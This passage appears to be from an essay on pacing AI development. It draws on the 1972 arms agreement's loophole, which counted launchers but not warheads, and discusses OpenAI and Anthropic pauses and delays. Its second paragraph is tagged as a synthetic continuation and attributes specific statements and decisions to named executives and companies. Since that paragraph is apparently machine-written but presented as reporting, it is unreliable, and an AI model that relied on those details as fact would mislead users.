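The 1972 agreement also had a flaw that should worry anyone who hopes to pace AI. Satellites could count launchers but not the warheads on each missile, and the agreement limited only launchers. Both countries kept to the freeze while putting more warheads on their missiles. OpenAI's researchers did something similar in August when they moved their computing from Astra to other models, although they weren't trying to evade a rule.

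Nobody has yet tried a verified, mutual slowdown in AI, so the evidence on whether one would hold is indirect. Hassabis and Amodei have both said they would favour pausing if everyone else did, which is easy to say. No competitor is known to have matched either of OpenAI's pauses in 2026, but both were responses to its own accidents rather than offers to rivals. Anthropic's delay is a better test. According to Amodei, it moved the start of pretraining from November to January, and competitors know about it. If OpenAI and Google speed up to take advantage of the delay, Anthropic will find it much harder to justify the next one to its new shareholders.
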